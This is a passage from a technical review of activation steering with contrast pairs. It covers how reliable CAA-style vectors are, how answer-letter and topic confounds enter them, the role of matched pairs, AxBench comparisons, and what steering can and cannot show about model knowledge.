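
Ideas can also spread without being cited. Emmons had repeatedly heard other researchers explain why CCS works, which suggests that people discussed it widely in the community where the first posts on activation addition appeared. The papers on CCS and ActAdd both thank Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, for discussions or comments. Such contacts made influence possible but don't show that it happened. Dated drafts, early code or the authors' own recollections would be better evidence, especially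 for the use of principal component analysis in *Representation Engineering*, where influence was possible and a very similar published method was available to the authors.

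## How well do steering vectors made from contrast pairs work?

Panickssery and colleagues scored CAA by averaging across 50 test questions for each behaviour. An average can rise even if steering makes the behaviour less likely on many of the questions. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on each question separately and found that steering often made the intended answer less likely.

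### How often does steering go the wrong way?

Tan and colleagues made CAA vectors for 40 datasets, most of them from the Anthropic evaluation set that had also supplied CAA's questions. They tested the vectors on two chat models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Qwen 1.5 with 14 billion. They randomised whether A or B was the positive answer.

They subtracted the negative answer's logit from the positive answer's. Logits are the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. They measured this difference while adding the vector at seven strengths, with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line to the results. The slope of the line is the steerability. If the difference rises from −1 to 3 as the multiplier goes from −1 to 1, the steerability is 2. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

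Steerability varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope. In some, such as the dataset on preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, the questions formed two clusters, so the average steerability described few of them well.

The answer letter accounts for part of this variation. Many vectors worked better when the positive answer had a particular letter, even though randomising the letters should have made them cancel in the average. The favoured letter was B in a dataset about corrigibility and A in one about whether the model knows it is a language model. In the many datasets with "Yes" and "No" as the options, steering toward "Yes" was generally easier. These biases explained much of the variation in some datasets and little in others.

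Tan and colleagues did not establish why the biases survive balancing. One possibility is that the letters contribute unequal amounts. Suppose the letter adds 3 toward A when A is the positive answer, but only 1 toward B when B is. The balanced average then keeps a push of (3 − 1)/2 = 1 toward A. If the behaviour part of the vector raises the positive answer's lead over the other answer by 0.5, steering raises that lead by 1.5 when A is positive and lowers it by 0.5 when B is. Steering then raises the lead by 0.5 on average, but moves half of the answers the wrong way.

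In 2025, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reported similar results for 36 of these datasets on the same Llama 2 model. Braun and his co-authors computed each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering helped on average, but it reduced the positive answer's lead on about a third of the questions, with a range of 3% to 50% across datasets.

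Tan and colleagues also tested whether a vector still works when instructions encouraging or discouraging the behaviour are added to the user's message or the system prompt. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompt usually remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, though the effect was weaker on average. Vectors carried over better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback, because people would often use steering to produce behaviour that a model does not normally show.

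The same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues infer that steering success depends mostly on the dataset. But both models are now old, and both studies relied on multiple-choice questions.

### Why are some behaviours easier to steer?

Braun and his co-authors looked for an explanation in the difference vectors that CAA averages. They measured how closely each one points in the same direction as the steering vector, using cosine similarity:

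cos(d, v) = (d · v) / (length of d × length of v)

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The table compares two invented datasets with two pairs each.

| Dataset | Difference vectors | Steering vector | Cosine similarity of each difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | (2, 1) and (2, −1) | (2, 0) | 0.89 |
| Scattered | (2, 6) and (2, −6) | (2, 0) | 0.32 |

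Both datasets give the same steering vector, but it approximates the differences from individual pairs well only in the consistent dataset. Across the 36 real datasets, higher cosine similarity was associated with larger effects and fewer answers moved in the wrong direction.

A related measure also predicted success. Project the positive and negative activations onto the steering vector, and compare the distance between the two group averages with the spread within the groups:

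d′ = |mean of positives − mean of negatives| / √(½ (variance of positives + variance of negatives))

Datasets with a higher d′, the distance between the two groups' averages divided by their standard deviation, were easier to steer. If the averages are 1 and −1 and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily.

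Braun and his co-authors conclude that steering is unreliable when a behaviour does not correspond to one coherent direction. In the thesis that extends this work, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun suggests that adding the same vector everywhere is too simple a change for many behaviours. The correlations fit this explanation, but poor data could also produce them. The differences would scatter if a dataset's questions were ambiguous or its labels covered several behaviours.

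### How does an unintended difference enter the vector?

An unwanted feature enters the vector if it appears on one side of the pairs more often than the other, as the answer word does when "Yes" is right more often than "No". If the feature is in the positive text in a fraction q of the pairs and in the negative text in the rest, the vector keeps a fraction 2q − 1 of it, which is none when q is one half and all when q is 1.

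For many prompt pairs, q is close to 1 for several features at once. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) represents formality by contrasting "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" with "Text a friend about how the quarter went". These prompts also differ in medium and reader. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that positive and negative prompts often differ in length, grammar or answer format, and treats constructing the contrast as a central problem in steering. *AmbiSteer* (2026), which steers models that process both images and text, notes that pairs of complete responses may also differ substantially in length and wording, as well as in how they deal with an ambiguous question.

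*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested how an unwanted topic affects steering for ten concepts. It compared a dataset with the natural mixture of topics to one of the same size in which about 90% of the examples came from a single group of topics. On a scale from 0 to 2, text steered with a vector based on averages scored 0.565 for the mixed dataset and 0.306 for the skewed one. The skewed vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the direction for the topic, so the topic's direction accounted for about 72% (0.849²) of the vector's squared length.

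When an experimenter knows the topic direction, removing it is straightforward. If u is that direction with length one, the corrected vector is

v′ = v − (v · u) · u

For example, if v is (10, 2) and the first entry represents the topic, then u is (1, 0) and v′ is (0, 2). This correction raised the score on the skewed data to 0.583, slightly above the score on the mixed data. The paper's own method, which doesn't need topic labels, scored 0.543. This method is also abbreviated CCS but is unrelated to contrast-consistent search.

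### When the vector learns the answer label

An unwanted feature can also make steering look more successful than it is. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. The task was to classify whether a statement followed from a premise or contradicted it, and the model labelled every pair "follows". This was correct when the premise was "Alice is a friend of Bob" and the statement was "Bob is a friend of Alice", but wrong when the premise was "Alice is married to Bob" and the statement was "Alice is married to Alice".

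Yuan and Vlachos made a vector by subtracting the average activation on failed answers from the average on successful ones. When they added it only to the questions with contradictions, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%. When they added it to questions the model already answered well, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model reported contradictions that were not there. This suggests that the vector had not repaired the model's reasoning.

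The vector mostly pushed the model toward the answer "contradiction". The model's success on contradictions depended almost entirely on whether it gave this answer, so the average could not separate better reasoning from a preference for the label. Taking the top principal component instead didn't help, and accuracy on the familiar questions fell to 44.2%. On three other reasoning tests, raising the label's logit had the same effect as the vector.

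Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, looked for a similar confusion between answer letters and meanings. They used NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour as taboo, normal or expected in particular circumstances. Each pair described the same behaviour in the same setting, but with circumstances that changed the label. For instance, talking in a cinema might be normal before the film and taboo during it.

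Gao and colleagues made the vectors by averaging activation differences just before the answer, using prompts that always listed A as taboo, B as normal and C as expected. To test whether each vector represented a meaning or a letter, they kept it fixed and reassigned the letters in the test questions. The vector for "expected" should favour whichever letter now stood for "expected" if it represented the meaning, but should still favour C if it represented the letter.

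The table gives average results for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families. Each number is the change in the target answer's log-likelihood lead, minus the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meanings of A, B and C in the test | Effect toward the original letter | Effect toward the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
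| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Averaging over the six assignments gives a rough estimate of how much each influence contributed. Each meaning takes each letter equally often, so a vector that acted only on letters would have an average effect of zero on meaning, and vice versa. The actual averages are 3.6 for letters and 1.0 for meaning. Their sum, 4.6, is almost exactly the effect under the original assignment, so the two influences seem to be additive. By this estimate, over three quarters of the original gain came from the letters.

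Gao and colleagues found that a component with only 15.4% of the vector's squared length produced 96.3% of the effect on the letters. With that component removed, the vector had almost no effect on the letters, but its effect matched the meaning no better than before. When they instead took the vector from the end of the scenario, before the model had read the answer options, the effect on the letters fell by 98%.

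The result gives researchers reason to be careful about how they test steering vectors, but it does not show that the published CAA vectors mostly encode letters, because CAA's questions vary which letter is positive. Gao and colleagues also worked about three quarters of the way through each model, whereas the best layer for CAA in the smaller Llama 2 model was about 40% of the way through. Halfway through the models, the vectors followed the letters no more than the meanings. The outcome also varied by task and model. On a dataset of moral judgements, where Gao and colleagues used middle layers, the vectors followed meaning under all five new assignments. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the vectors followed the letters in three models and the meaning in Qwen.

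Gao and colleagues also tested three of the original CAA vectors on open-ended questions, with both sizes of Llama 2. Three language models rated 918 answers, and their ratings agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 180. The vectors increased hallucination by 1.60 points and sycophancy by 1.11, but did not clearly change refusal (−0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.54 to 0.18). On multiple-choice questions, the vectors appeared to increase refusal by a large amount and reduce sycophancy. CAA's own tests had shown the same mismatch between the two question formats, so one group's choice of judge is unlikely to explain it.

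CCS can pick out a prominent feature such as "Banana" instead of truth, even if that feature is unrelated to the right answer, whereas a labelled average includes any feature that always accompanies the label, prominent or not.

### How much does the pairing contribute?

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) states that almost all steering methods need contrastive samples, and counts this as a limitation of the field. These samples must include positive and negative examples, but the examples don't have to be matched one to one. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) computes a sentiment vector from separate groups of positive and negative sentences. It recommends comparing alternative answers to the same input where they exist, because this reduces the influence of content.

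Matched pairs are sometimes impractical to collect. *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR* (2026) steers speech recognition systems using the difference between a standard group of speakers and another group. An earlier method compared recordings of the same text, but few speech datasets contain these. Instead, the newer method averages each speaker's recordings first and then averages across the group, so that speakers with many recordings don't dominate. The groups can still differ in what they talk about.

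The experiment with skewed topics gives some idea of how much matching helps. In the skewed data, removing the topic almost doubled the score, and pairs matched on topic would also have cancelled the topic's effect. With a good mixture of topics, matching would help much less.

Braun's thesis measured how many pairs a stable vector needs by comparing vectors made from random subsets of 500 pairs with the vector made from all 500. For most of the 36 datasets, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. Datasets that were easier to steer needed fewer pairs. Because each subset was part of the full set, the similarity is somewhat higher than it would be for independent samples. A stable vector can also represent the wrong feature, since a feature that always accompanies the label is just as stable as the behaviour.

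Braun and his co-authors also varied how the two texts in a pair differed. In CAA's format, only the final answer differs. In other formats, the prompts contained instructions or five worked examples that encouraged the behaviour in one text and discouraged it in the other, with or without the final answer. None of the seven formats they tried clearly steered better than the rest, so CAA's closely matched texts had no visible advantage over pairs that differed in many words. But all seven formats used the same questions on both sides, so the comparison does not show how well pairs without matched questions would work.

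The vectors from different formats often pointed in different directions. Their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86 even when they came from the same questions. Several directions can have similar effects on a model's answers, so successful steering does not show that the pairs have isolated the one direction that represents a behaviour.

Pairing also helps predict whether steering is likely to work. The average difference is the same however the texts are paired, but the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and that average depends on the pairing. If the texts in each pair were about different topics, the differences would scatter even for a behaviour with a very clear direction. When the paired texts are matched, the scatter depends more on the behaviour.

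### Steering without matched pairs in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many ways of finding a direction from the same unmatched data. It used two Gemma 2 chat models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Each concept had 72 positive and 72 negative training examples. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive responses, which had to include the concept. The negative examples were the Gemma models' ordinary responses to other instructions and were the same for every concept.

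For the steering test, a language model rated each output from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

This makes the overall score low if any one of them is low. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0.5 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 2) = 1, and any rating of 0 makes the overall score 0. For detection, Wu and colleagues reported the AUROC. The table shows the averages for some of the methods.

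| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a form of finetuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LAT with random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Top principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Labelled probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

In AxBench, asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than adding the difference of means. The gap was larger on the 9-billion-parameter model, where prompting scored about 1.07 and the difference of means at most 0.32. ReFT-r1, a method from the same paper, came closer to prompting by training a direction both to detect the concept and to produce suitable responses. Steering had often beaten prompting in CAA's own tests, but those tests measured only which of two letters the model chose. In AxBench, the model had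 to write a useful response that also included the concept, and with every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following the instruction.

In AxBench, the difference of means steered more than twice as well as a labelled probe, although both were equally good at detection. Li and colleagues had found a similar gap in their experiments on truthful answers. AxBench's examples were not matched pairs, so the difference of means does not need matched pairs to steer better than a probe.

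AxBench does not show how well LAT works with good contrast pairs, because Wu and colleagues paired activations at random. The two activations in a pair usually had nothing in common, so subtracting one from the other did not cancel features such as topic. The same would happen with shuffled CCS pairs. The differences then varied most along the same direction as the single activations, so LAT here amounted to principal component analysis without pairs, apart from scaling every difference to the same length. LAT and principal component analysis had similar steering scores, 0.127 and 0.105. This would be expected if LAT's benefit from pairs depends on careful matching, but Wu and colleagues did not run LAT on matched pairs.

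The unmatched examples may also have made the difference-of-means vectors less effective. The positive and negative responses had different authors and answered instructions drawn from different mixtures of ordinary text, code and mathematics. A vector made from them could capture GPT-4o mini's style as well as the concept. Matched examples might therefore have narrowed the gap with prompting, though AxBench does not show by how much.

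Contrasting texts are a convenient way to find useful directions, but sparse autoencoders can find them without pairs or labels. These networks learn to describe activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. In AxBench, they steered worse than the difference of means. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this was partly because of how Wu and colleagues chose and described the features. With features chosen using labels, the autoencoders came close to LoRA. However, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) says that sparse autoencoders have shown no clear advantage in comparable settings.

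Persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025 to represent character traits in a model, also rely on labelled groups. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the procedure starts with a plain-language description of a trait, automatically obtains activations with and without the trait, and subtracts one group's average from the other's. Developers can add the vector to strengthen the trait, subtract it to suppress changes that finetuning has introduced, or use it to monitor the model. Later researchers made ten such vectors, one for each end of each "Big Five" personality dimension, and combined them to control several traits together. Because each vector is a difference of means, it can pick up anything else that consistently distinguishes the two groups.

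### What steering leaves open about knowledge

In all of these steering tests, the experimenters chose a behaviour or concept, decided which texts showed it, and measured whether the model's output moved toward it. The results show that differences between labelled texts can change a model's behaviour, though not always reliably. They do not show whether such differences can reveal an answer the experimenter doesn't already have.

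Even an improvement in accuracy would not show that a vector had uncovered knowledge. The vector that Yuan and Vlachos tested corrected every wrong answer about contradictions, but it did so by favouring one label. Someone who saw only those questions could have concluded that steering had brought out the model's existing knowledge of the contradictions.

High detection scores are no better as evidence, because the concepts in AxBench were visible in the text. A classifier that counted words and had no access to activations reached an AUROC of 0.914, close to the 0.942 that difference of means reached. CCS was meant for a harder case, where one can't tell from a statement's text whether the model represents it as true.

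When the label is truth, the feature most likely to accompany it is human opinion, because people label the statements they believe as true. The share q is 1 for this feature even if the pairs balance letters, topics and wording. An experimenter could separate truth from opinion only by including questions that the labellers get wrong, along with the correct answers.
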